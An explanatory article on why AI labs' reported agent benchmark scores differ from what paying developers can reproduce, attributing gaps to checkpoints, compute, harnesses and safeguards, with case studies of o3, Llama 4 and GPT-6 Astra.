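# The gap between benchmarked agent capability and the AI products the public can use

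## What a benchmark score measures and what a developer can use

When an AI laboratory announces the share of tasks its new model solves in a public test, developers who pay for the model of the same name often cannot reproduce the figure. Both results can be correct, because the laboratory may have tested another version of the model, let it compute for longer, run it with different software, or switched off the filters that block dangerous requests. Buyers and funders choose between AI systems partly on such figures, but laboratories rarely publish enough detail to tell which of these causes explains the difference.

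Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, compared two published results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. The results were for nominally the same model from the same provider but differed by about ten points. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still could not tell which one to cite. The two teams had used different software around the model, and the official version of that software had changed in the meantime. Moghadasi and Ghaderi then scored, from 0 to 1, how fully eight well-known papers on agent benchmarks describe their test runs. The average was 0.38, and none of the eight gave the cost of running the models. The average is rough because one auditor did the scoring in a single pass.

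### One task from prompt to grade

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a code editor. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a fixed way of grading them, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks the agent solves. For example, in a task adapted from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the agent must repair a website that lets anyone log in by leaving the password field empty.

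The tester first puts a copy of the site's code on an isolated machine. A program called the harness (some sources say "scaffold") then writes an opening message with general instructions, a description of the fault and a list of available tools. It sends this message to the laboratory's API, the programming interface through which developers send requests to a model. Developers pay by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, costs $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million tokens returned, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

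The request specifies a model by name. That name points to a checkpoint, which is one saved version of the model, and several checkpoints may exist under one product name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi warn that providers re-point names to other checkpoints without notice, so two papers on "gpt-4o" dated six months apart may concern different models. The request can also set the reasoning effort (low, medium, high or max), which controls how much test-time compute the model uses. Test-time compute is computation for answering, as opposed to training.

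Many products add a safeguard classifier, a separate filter that screens requests or outputs and blocks or diverts those it flags as dangerous. Fable 5.2 has such filters for cybersecurity and biology. When the cybersecurity filter stops a request, an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers as a fallback, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An ordinary repair to a login page should pass the filter. But the filter blocks exploit writing, so it may also stop an agent that builds a working attack to confirm the fault.

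If the request goes through, the model returns text. It cannot open a file itself, so it writes a line requesting the file. The harness reads that line, opens the file, adds the contents to the conversation and sends everything back. The model has no memory of earlier steps beyond what the harness sends it. This loop may repeat dozens of times while the agent finds the faulty check, rewrites it and runs the site's tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists what the harness controls: what the model sees at each step, how to treat a badly formed request, whether to retry after an error, what to cut when the conversation grows too long, and when to stop.

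The grade then depends on the final state of the code, not on what the agent says in its closing message. Automatic tests try to log in with an empty password and with none at all, and the site must refuse both. SWE-bench Verified, which takes its tasks from real bug reports in popular Python projects, is graded in much the same way. A fix passes only if the failing tests now pass and no other tests break.

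### The score as a function of four components

A score therefore depends on the whole configuration. It can be written as S(m, c, h, g), where m is the checkpoint, c the compute, h the harness and g the safeguards. S is the average percentage of tasks solved over many runs, with the task set and grading held fixed. The blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* uses a similar function of model, settings, harness and scoring, and Zhang and colleagues write B(M, H) for model and harness alone. Compute and safeguards are separate variables here because laboratories sell and restrict them separately.

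Each of the four can differ between a test and a product:

- Checkpoint: METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, received an early version of the model behind Fable 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released, as the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, points out.
- Compute: a developer may not even get the effort level that he or she requests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that the effort setting for the open model GPT-OSS got lost between the intermediary OpenRouter and the hosting service Amazon Bedrock. The model then performed equally at all three levels.
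- Harness: on SWE-bench Verified, Grok 4 solved 58.6% of tasks in a public harness and 72–75% in the one built by its own developer, xAI, in figures that Zhang and colleagues collected.
- Safeguards: the same prompt can succeed through OpenAI's own API and fail through Microsoft's Azure service under its content policy. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, note that a tester cannot distinguish such a failure from incompetence.

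Such differences also explain the two sets of scores for OpenAI's o3 and the two scores for its GPT-6 Astra on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

The test machine must stay fixed too. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six settings for the machine's resources, because a momentary jump in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Scores can also vary by chance when everything is fixed. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 of 15 customer-service tasks in one run and 13 of 15 in a rerun with the same configuration. A difference of 13 percentage points on a benchmark that small may therefore be due to chance.

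The gap is the score of the reported configuration (subscript 1) minus the score of the available one (subscript 0):

gap = S(m₁, c₁, h₁, g₁) − S(m₀, c₀, h₀, g₀)

The gap is negative when a product does better than the model did in the official test, for instance because a developer has found a harness that suits the model better. "Available" also needs a definition, since anyone with API access can choose among effort levels and harnesses. The gap is at least as large when measured against the default settings as against the best settings on sale, so anyone reporting its size should say which settings they used.

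Two other faults make scores misleading but are not part of the gap. The first is flawed test questions, which can fail a capable agent in either configuration. Anthropic describes one task whose checker looks for a file in a location not given in the instructions. The second is training on the test, which raises scores but, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out, does not explain why two reports on the same model and benchmark differ.

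### Dividing the gap among its causes

How many points of a gap are attributed to each component can depend on the order in which the components are considered, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a laboratory reports 80% and the configuration on general sale scores 58%, a gap of 22 points. The public configuration uses a slightly weaker checkpoint and a lower effort setting. Its harness stops the agent after forty steps, while the laboratory's allows hundreds. It also has a classifier that stops a few of the tasks.

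If a developer replaces the laboratory's components with the public ones one at a time, the public checkpoint lowers the score from 80 to 78, lower effort to 68, the public harness to 62 and the classifier to 58. Lower effort appears to account for 10 points of the loss and the harness for 6. If the developer changes the harness before the effort, the score falls from 80 to 78 with the checkpoint, 64 with the harness, 62 with lower effort and 58 with the classifier. The harness then appears to account for 14 points and lower effort for only 2. High effort helps only if the agent has enough steps to use it, so the loss of the points that effort and the harness produce together is attributed to whichever changes first.

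| Component (invented numbers) | Points lost, effort changed before harness | Points lost, harness changed before effort | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Compute | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Harness | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Safeguards | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Whole gap | 22 | 22 | 22 |

Banks have the same difficulty explaining a year-to-year change in a loss forecast when several inputs have changed. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) shows that if the inputs are replaced one at a time, the steps add up exactly to the whole difference in any order, because each intermediate result is added once and subtracted once. When inputs interact, however, each input's share generally depends on the order. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) makes explicit that no order is better justified in theory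 than another. The usual remedy is to average each input's share over all possible orders, which gives the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. Four components have 24 orders. Compute changes before the harness in half of them, so compute gets (10 + 2)/2 = 6 points and the harness gets (6 + 14)/2 = 10.

The average is a fair convention, but it may not be the number a developer needs. In the example, a developer who has the public version and can change only the harness would gain 6 points, from 58 to 64, because the low effort setting stays in place. Computing the average also takes 2^k runs of the benchmark for k components, because it requires a score for every mixture of old and new components. Four components require 16 scores, 14 of them beyond the two already known, and a tester must be able to run every mixture.

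*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested how five harness features interact by running all 32 combinations of them on a question-answering test. One feature, a prompt for the model to review its own work after each step, had opposite effects on two models when added to an agent that already had tools. It lowered the score of a small model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters) by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised the score of the 70-billion-parameter version by the same amount. The harm to the small model held up over ten repetitions, but the gain for the larger one rests on a single run. The same feature can therefore help one model and hurt another. Within the small model, adding up the separate effects of the five features explained about 92% of the variation among the 32 combinations, and including interaction terms made predictions worse. When effects add up like this, the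 order in which a developer replaces components hardly matters.

Harness and compute are harder to separate because a harness largely determines how many tokens an agent uses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points across harnesses, while the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. In tests on 642 coding tasks for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, but GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three harnesses. "The same compute" may therefore mean the same effort setting or the same number of tokens, and a comparison that fixes one lets the other vary.

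The *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tests suggest that the harness doesn't always matter much for the score. The choice among three harnesses explained 0.3% of the variance in success, the choice among three models 2.7% and the task 32%. The harness and model shares look small partly because chance and task difficulty dominate the outcome of any single attempt. If about half of all attempts succeed, a 0.3% share means that a harness's average success rate typically lies about three percentage points from the mean across harnesses. That is still far smaller than the difference for Grok 4.

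### Levels of access

How a laboratory releases a model determines which of these mixtures an outsider can run. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options on a scale from fully closed to fully open, with staged release, hosted services, APIs and downloadable models in between. It treats vetting as a separate choice, which a laboratory can combine with a hosted service, an API or a download. Six levels matter for the gap.

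| Level of access | Who can use the model | What an outsider can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only | The laboratory's staff | Nothing directly; outsiders depend on what the laboratory publishes |
| Selected testers | Organisations that the laboratory invites, often before release | Scores of an unreleased checkpoint, sometimes without safeguards, on the laboratory's terms and timetable |
| Vetted customers | Organisations that the laboratory has approved | Scores with looser safeguards, which only other approved customers can repeat |
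| The laboratory's own app | Subscribers | How the finished product performs, in the laboratory's harness |
| General API | Any paying developer | Scores in many harnesses and at every effort level on sale, with the public checkpoint and safeguards |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with enough hardware | The effect of each component, on a checkpoint that does not change |

The same model can be available at several levels of access at once. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release. Any paying customer can now use it as Fable 5.2. Organisations that apply through a verification programme for cybersecurity or another for the life sciences can use it with looser safeguards as Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security reports that enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a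 product Anthropic built for the single job of scanning code for vulnerabilities.

Invited testers see more than customers do, though often briefly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For testers who must wait for the commercial release, safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and request limits may prevent enough runs for a statistically sound result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets API access, preferably with adjustable reasoning effort, as the minimum for outside assessment, but developers decide whether to grant even this.

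A developer with ordinary API access can vary only the compute and the harness, because the checkpoint and safeguards are fixed at their public versions. This leaves at most 4 of the 16 mixtures to test. In the invented example, a developer who could buy the laboratory's effort level and obtain its harness would reach 74%. The remaining 6 points would come from the checkpoint and the classifier together, and no test through the public API could show how much each contributed.

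## Tested versions and computing budgets that are not on sale

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored lower in its released version than in preview, and both the checkpoint and the compute had changed between the two tests. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, tested a preview version in December 2024 and the released version in April 2025. On the same 100 puzzles, the preview's best score was 87.5% and the released model's best valid score was 53%.

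### o3 before and after its release

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize keeps 100 puzzles private to detect models that do well only on the published ones.

OpenAI asked for the December test to be run at two levels of compute, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). With six separate attempts at each puzzle, o3-preview solved 75.7% of them. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 87.5%, using about 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize later calculated the cost using the price of OpenAI's o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which gives $26 per puzzle for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger. People had solved the puzzles for ARC Prize at roughly $5 each.

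The additional compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones. Dividing each run's tokens by its number of puzzles and samples gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both cases. ARC Prize could only presume that some kind of evaluator model guided the system from so many attempts to one answer.

Four months later OpenAI released o3 with three effort levels, and ARC Prize ran the puzzles again.

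| Version | Setting | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| o3-preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | High effort | No valid score |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium effort | 53% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low effort | 41% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists five differences between the o3 preview and the released o3. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that it was smaller and had a different architecture. The released model accepted images, while the preview worked only with text. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products. It had trained the preview on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but did not train the released model on them directly. Customers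 also could not buy as much test-time compute as the preview had used.

ARC Prize wrote in December that OpenAI had used 75% of the public training set, and in April that OpenAI had used 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". The December wording is narrower and more plausible, since ARC Prize keeps the 100 test puzzles private. Practice on the training set would not give away any test answers, but it would teach a model the format and the usual sorts of rule, which could raise its score by many points. ARC Prize had not tested a version of the preview without this training, so its effect is unknown.

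These results only roughly separate the effect of computation from that of the model checkpoint. The preview scored 87.5% and the released model 53%, a difference of 34.5 points. Cutting the preview from 1,024 samples to 6 lowered its score by 11.8 points with the same checkpoint. The remaining 22.7 points cannot be attributed to the change of checkpoint alone, because six attempts of 56,000 tokens each may still use more computation than one answer at medium effort. A developer could have bought 1,024 answers per puzzle from the released o3, but the score would not have been comparable without OpenAI's method of combining them.

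A full run at high effort would have shown how much of the loss a customer could recover by paying for more reasoning. ARC Prize tried one, but o3 often timed out or failed to respond. It returned answers to 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those, about 30, were correct. Depending on how it would have done on the other 63, its full score could have been anywhere from 30%, which is lower than at low effort, to 93%, which is higher than the preview's best.

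The true figure is probably well below 82%, because the missing puzzles were not random. Answers that came back early were more often right, and models running with less compute tended to fail the puzzles whose answers never came back. ARC Prize regards the 82% as an upper bound at best and kept it off the leaderboard. The medium-effort score has a similar but smaller problem. ARC Prize counted seven missing answers out of 100 as wrong, so a complete run would have scored between 53% and 60%.

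### o3 on FrontierMath

The second well-known o3 result concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, it claimed a score slightly above 25%, while models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and measured about 10% (Dataconomy, 2025). In *OpenAI’s o3*, Crouse summarises results in which o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model released at the same time, outscored o3 with 15–19%.

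The difference is too large to be due to chance. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more test-time compute, or a different selection of problems. The November 2024 edition had 180 problems, and Epoch AI tested the released model on 290. OpenAI pointed to a difference in checkpoints. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said that the company had optimised the released model for cost, speed and general usefulness, according to Candid.Technology.

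The change of problems cannot fully explain the lower score if the 290 problems included the earlier 180. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. Even if o3 had failed all 110 added problems, it would have scored 45/290, or 15.5%, which is above what Epoch AI measured.

Compute is the explanation with the best evidence. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's research chief, said at the presentation that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". Dataconomy reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's 10%. If that lower score came from the preview with an ordinary amount of compute, compute explains nearly the whole gap and the new checkpoint very little. But the lower bound could refer to something else, such as a stricter way of counting answers.

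The harness's effect remains unclear, but results for another model, o3-mini, show that it could matter. OpenAI reported that o3-mini at high effort solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when told to use a Python tool. Epoch AI got 11% in its own harness, also at high effort. Repeated attempts cannot explain the 21-point gap, since OpenAI counted only the first. Epoch AI suggested much the same possible causes as for o3 and added, in a comment quoted in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, "We lack full insight into their methods."

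Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* also explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has the solutions to all of them except a holdout set. OpenAI was to receive only the questions for that set of 50 problems. The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that he believed OpenAI's figure but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout set. Access to solutions would help explain the gap only if it had raised the preview's score more than the released model's, and there is no public evidence either way.

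In June 2026, Epoch AI published a new version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Such errors would have affected both tests, so neither 25% nor 10% is a reliable estimate of how much research mathematics o3 could do.

### Llama 4 and tuning for a leaderboard

The dispute over Meta's Llama 4 was about tuning. The version ranked on the Arena leaderboard in 2025 was a variant tuned for chat, and Meta released a different one to developers. Arena ranks models by the votes of people who compare two answers side by side, so a variant that writes more agreeable answers can rise without solving more tasks.

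Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted its scores by publishing results from an internal version. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the benchmark results. His admission is strong evidence against the denial, but it does not show how large the effect was. For o3, by contrast, ARC Prize had scores for both versions on the same puzzles.

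### How more compute raises a score

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A higher effort setting lets it write more of them, so it can check a calculation or give up on an approach that isn't working. When ARC Prize raised the effort from low to medium, the released o3 gained 12 points on ARC-AGI-1 and o4-mini's score doubled from 21% to 42%. The checkpoint stayed the same in each comparison, so these results isolate the effect of compute better than the comparison with the preview does.

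The gain depends on how hard the tasks are. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the same change of setting raised o3's score only from 1.9% to 2.9%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $1.22 to $2.52. Extra effort can also be wasted on easy tasks. When o3 solved a puzzle at both medium and high effort, it consistently used more tokens at high effort to reach the same answer.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, has five effort settings. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reports the model's results on AA-Briefcase in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In this test, agents produce documents for simulated office projects from large collections of files. The company combines several kinds of grading into an Elo rating, the scale used in chess.

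| Claude Opus 5 on AA-Briefcase | Elo rating | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Max effort | 1720 | $17.79 |
| Xhigh effort | 1693 | $14.26 |
| High effort | 1606 | not given here |

The cost at the xhigh setting comes from The Decoder. By the usual Elo formula, a 27-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons, and a 114-point lead about 66%. The top setting costs a quarter more than the one below it and produces slightly better work. Anthropic sells both, so the effort setting creates a gap here only for developers who choose a lower one to save money or time.

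At low effort, Opus 5 cost only $0.43 per task on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average over several benchmarks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra*. At max effort it scored 63 on that version, compared with the 61 reported at its release in Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026). Artificial Analysis also lists Opus 5 at max effort with a score of 44, at an average of $11.82 and 24.7 minutes per task. The lower score must come from a different version of the index, because the model and setting are the same, and scores are comparable only within one version.

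The tester's own limits also matter. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, agents in version 5.0.1 of the index get up to 500 turns (exchanges between model and harness) for an AA-Briefcase task, but only 50 for a task in AutomationBench-AA, a test of routine office workflows. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI currently makes the model submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, and ends the conversation at one million. By comparison, o3-preview averaged 57 million tokens per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in its larger run.

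#### Longer time limits

A time limit lowers an agent's score only on tasks it would have completed with more time. The effect can therefore be large for one model and negligible for another on the same benchmark.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026, scored 82.0% on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 92.1% with an extended time limit. GPT-5.4's score rose only from 75.1% to 75.3%. If the time limit was the only difference, Mythos Preview was often still making progress when the shorter limit ran out, while GPT-5.4 had either finished or got stuck. R&D World, which took the scores from Anthropic's system card, does not give the length of either limit, and the longer runs may have differed in other ways.

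OpenAI removed a six-hour limit when it tested GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known software faults into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, this made little difference because both models work fast enough to finish within six hours.

Developers usually set their own time limits, so they can reproduce an extended run if the model is on sale. Only organisations Anthropic had approved could do this with Mythos Preview.

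#### Repeated attempts

Laboratories can also let a model try each task several times. Suppose it solves a task with probability p on any one attempt. It then fails that attempt with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt (p = 10%) and gets four attempts (k = 4), it fails all four with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and succeeds at least once with probability 34%. Counting a task as solved if any of the four attempts succeeds therefore more than triples the score without changing the model.

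In practice the gain is usually smaller. SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four, while the formula predicts 96.2% for four attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, much closer to the predicted 99.98%.

Sol falls so far short because p differs from task to task. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine scores 10% on the first attempt and still 10% after four. When k is greater than 1, 1 − (1 − p)^k is a concave function of p, so each further increase in p adds less than the one before. Its average over tasks of different difficulty is therefore at most its value at the average p, which means that putting a benchmark's average score into the formula gives an upper limit rather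 than a forecast.

The formula also requires someone or something to recognise the correct answer. A benchmark's grader can count a task as solved if any of the four attempts passes. Developers can check some work in a similar way, by running an exploit to see whether it works or putting a software repair through existing tests. But for a mathematical question with no known solution, they must choose among four different answers, and choosing at random brings the success rate back down from 34% to 10%.

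A majority vote works only if the correct answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win.

Both limits may explain why o3-preview did not get closer to 100% on ARC-AGI-1. If every puzzle had the same p and the system always recognised a correct answer, a score of 75.7% with six attempts would imply a p of about 21%, and success with 1,024 attempts would be practically certain. The actual score with 1,024 attempts was 87.5%, so o3-preview either never found the answer or failed to select it on one puzzle in eight.

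Some headline results depend on this kind of compute. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than everyone who had taken a two-hour engineering exam that Anthropic gives to job candidates. It used "parallel test-time compute", high effort and a 64,000-token reasoning budget, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. A developer who sends the exam once and takes the first answer is using a different configuration, even with the same checkpoint and effort level.

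### The revised scores on the Astra launch page

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a rare visible example of reported scores changing within a day or two. OpenAI published the announcement, withdrew it and republished it about two hours later with several different figures. Forlini compared archived copies of the page. A blog post by the software company Vellum also includes an early version of the coding table.

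| Benchmark and model | First version | Revised version | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better), GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better), GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
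| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Fable 5 | 42.0% | not known | 44.5% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |

Astra's reported score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% on the published page. With the benchmark's standard harness, Astra scored about 63%.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, harness and run. The spokesperson said the company had made corrections so that the figures would be its "best estimate of available model performance". Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised either, because all these components are typically still changing in the last days before a launch.

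Small test sets make such changes look large. FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public. Epoch AI scores models on the 41 private ones, so each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points. Fable 5.1's drop from 87.8% to 78% is a difference of four problems, and Sol's score changed by one problem.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical. When Forlini asked about "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get the highest score, they replied that it takes a company very little time and helps with marketing. They also complained that Astra's system card has "barely any details" about the hallucination test, not even the number of test items. Without those details, nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether 2% or 4.2% is the better figure.

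The revisions show no consistent bias. Some favoured Astra for a few hours, notably the lower hallucination rate and the lower FrontierMath scores for its competitors, but the most striking of these were gone by 5 September. Others helped Anthropic's models. For example, Fable 5 gained 2.5 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Astra gained 0.2.

But OpenAI does openly select for high scores. It states on its page that scores are "the maximum at any effort". It also says that it ran its models in a research environment or through the API, where results may differ slightly from those in ChatGPT. Taking the maximum can inflate a score by chance. Suppose five effort settings were equally good and each measured score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the five would then be about 3.5 points above the true value on average, and a customer who bought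 that setting would not get those extra points.

Sol's score on ExploitBench (June–August 2026) matters most for the gap, because OpenAI gave two explanations that have opposite implications. The company built this test from 20 serious vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and an agent must exploit each one to run code of its choice. Astra scored 39.0%, which is seven times Sol's score if Sol scored 5.5%, but 3.4 times if Sol scored 11.5%.

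On 4 September OpenAI told Forlini that it was considering a return to 5.5%, because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy for Sol. By that reasoning, 5.5% is the fair figure for the product. The page of 5 September shows 5.5%, but in a footnote OpenAI calls it an artefact of the benchmark's limit of 300 turns. OpenAI adds that customers who use Sol at max effort have no such limit, and that the model reached 11.5% "at similar settings" when it ran into fewer limits. If so, Sol as sold may do better than its official score of 5.5%.

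Both statements can be true if the run that scored 11.5% used an effort level customers can't buy and also had more room to finish. In that case, neither figure measures what a customer could get from Sol at max effort without the turn limit. On 10 September, OpenAI's page still showed the 5.5% figure and the same footnote.

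## The software around the model

The 300-turn limit that may have held Sol back on ExploitBench is a harness setting, and the choice of harness can change a score far more than it did there. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at max effort on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, in two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in one and 98.6% in the other, and the higher-scoring run cost a third less, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The harnesses differed mainly in how much information the model could carry from one move to the next.

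### What a harness does during a long task

An ARC-AGI-3 game comes without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player must work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine lessons from the earlier ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, reports that ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them had finished.

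For an AI model, the harness turns the game into an exchange of messages:

1. It presents the state. The model receives the current grid as text, along with a short general prompt.
2. It carries out the model's action and passes back the result. The model replies with the name of an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The harness finds that name in the reply, sends it to the game and returns the new grid. If a structured reply is malformed, the harness asks for another, as ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* explains.
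3. It keeps or discards the model's reasoning. OpenAI's models keep their intermediate steps private. On the next turn the model sees those steps again only if the harness has arranged for their return.
4. It shortens the history. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the conversation gets too long, the harness can delete the oldest messages (truncation) or replace them with a summary (compaction).
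5. It stops the run. ARC Prize cuts an agent off once it has used five times the human baseline number of actions on a level, because a full test of one model can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

ARC-AGI-3 requires models to remember a lot. In July 2026 the official harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Each grid has 4,096 cells, so this limit left room for at most about 42 grids. Games can last much longer. ARC Prize quotes a note that Astra wrote at frame 708 of one game. At that point, a model under the July limit could see no more than 6% of the frames so far.

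The scoring makes forgetting expensive. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent needs a actions, the level's score is

level score = (h/a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that finishes just before the cut-off gets 4%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but no game can count for more than 100%. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and completes no more scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. So a harness that discards what the agent learned in early levels lowers its score most on the later levels, which are worth the most points.

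### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. At the benchmark's launch, its prompt included the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." Private reasoning is not part of the reply, so the model keeps only the notes it writes there. Astra's notes were very compact. In one game, it wrote "rotate=(49,18)" to record which cell to click to rotate a piece.

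The Provider Adapter harness instead uses the memory functions that the model's provider designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. Neither harness gives the model a code interpreter or web search by default, according to ARC Prize's testing policy. ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort levels in each harness, on 55 unpublished games.

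| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Difference in points | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |

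Going from low to max effort adds 45.2 points in the Standard harness and 0.6 in the Provider Adapter. This is the same kind of interaction as in the invented example of the 22-point gap, but the figures are real and the effect is much larger. A developer who moves from low effort in the Standard harness to max effort in the adapter gains 81.1 points. The harness accounts for 35.9 of them if the effort changes first and 80.5 if the harness changes first, and effort accounts for the rest. Averaged over both orders, the harness accounts for 58.2 points and effort for 22.9.

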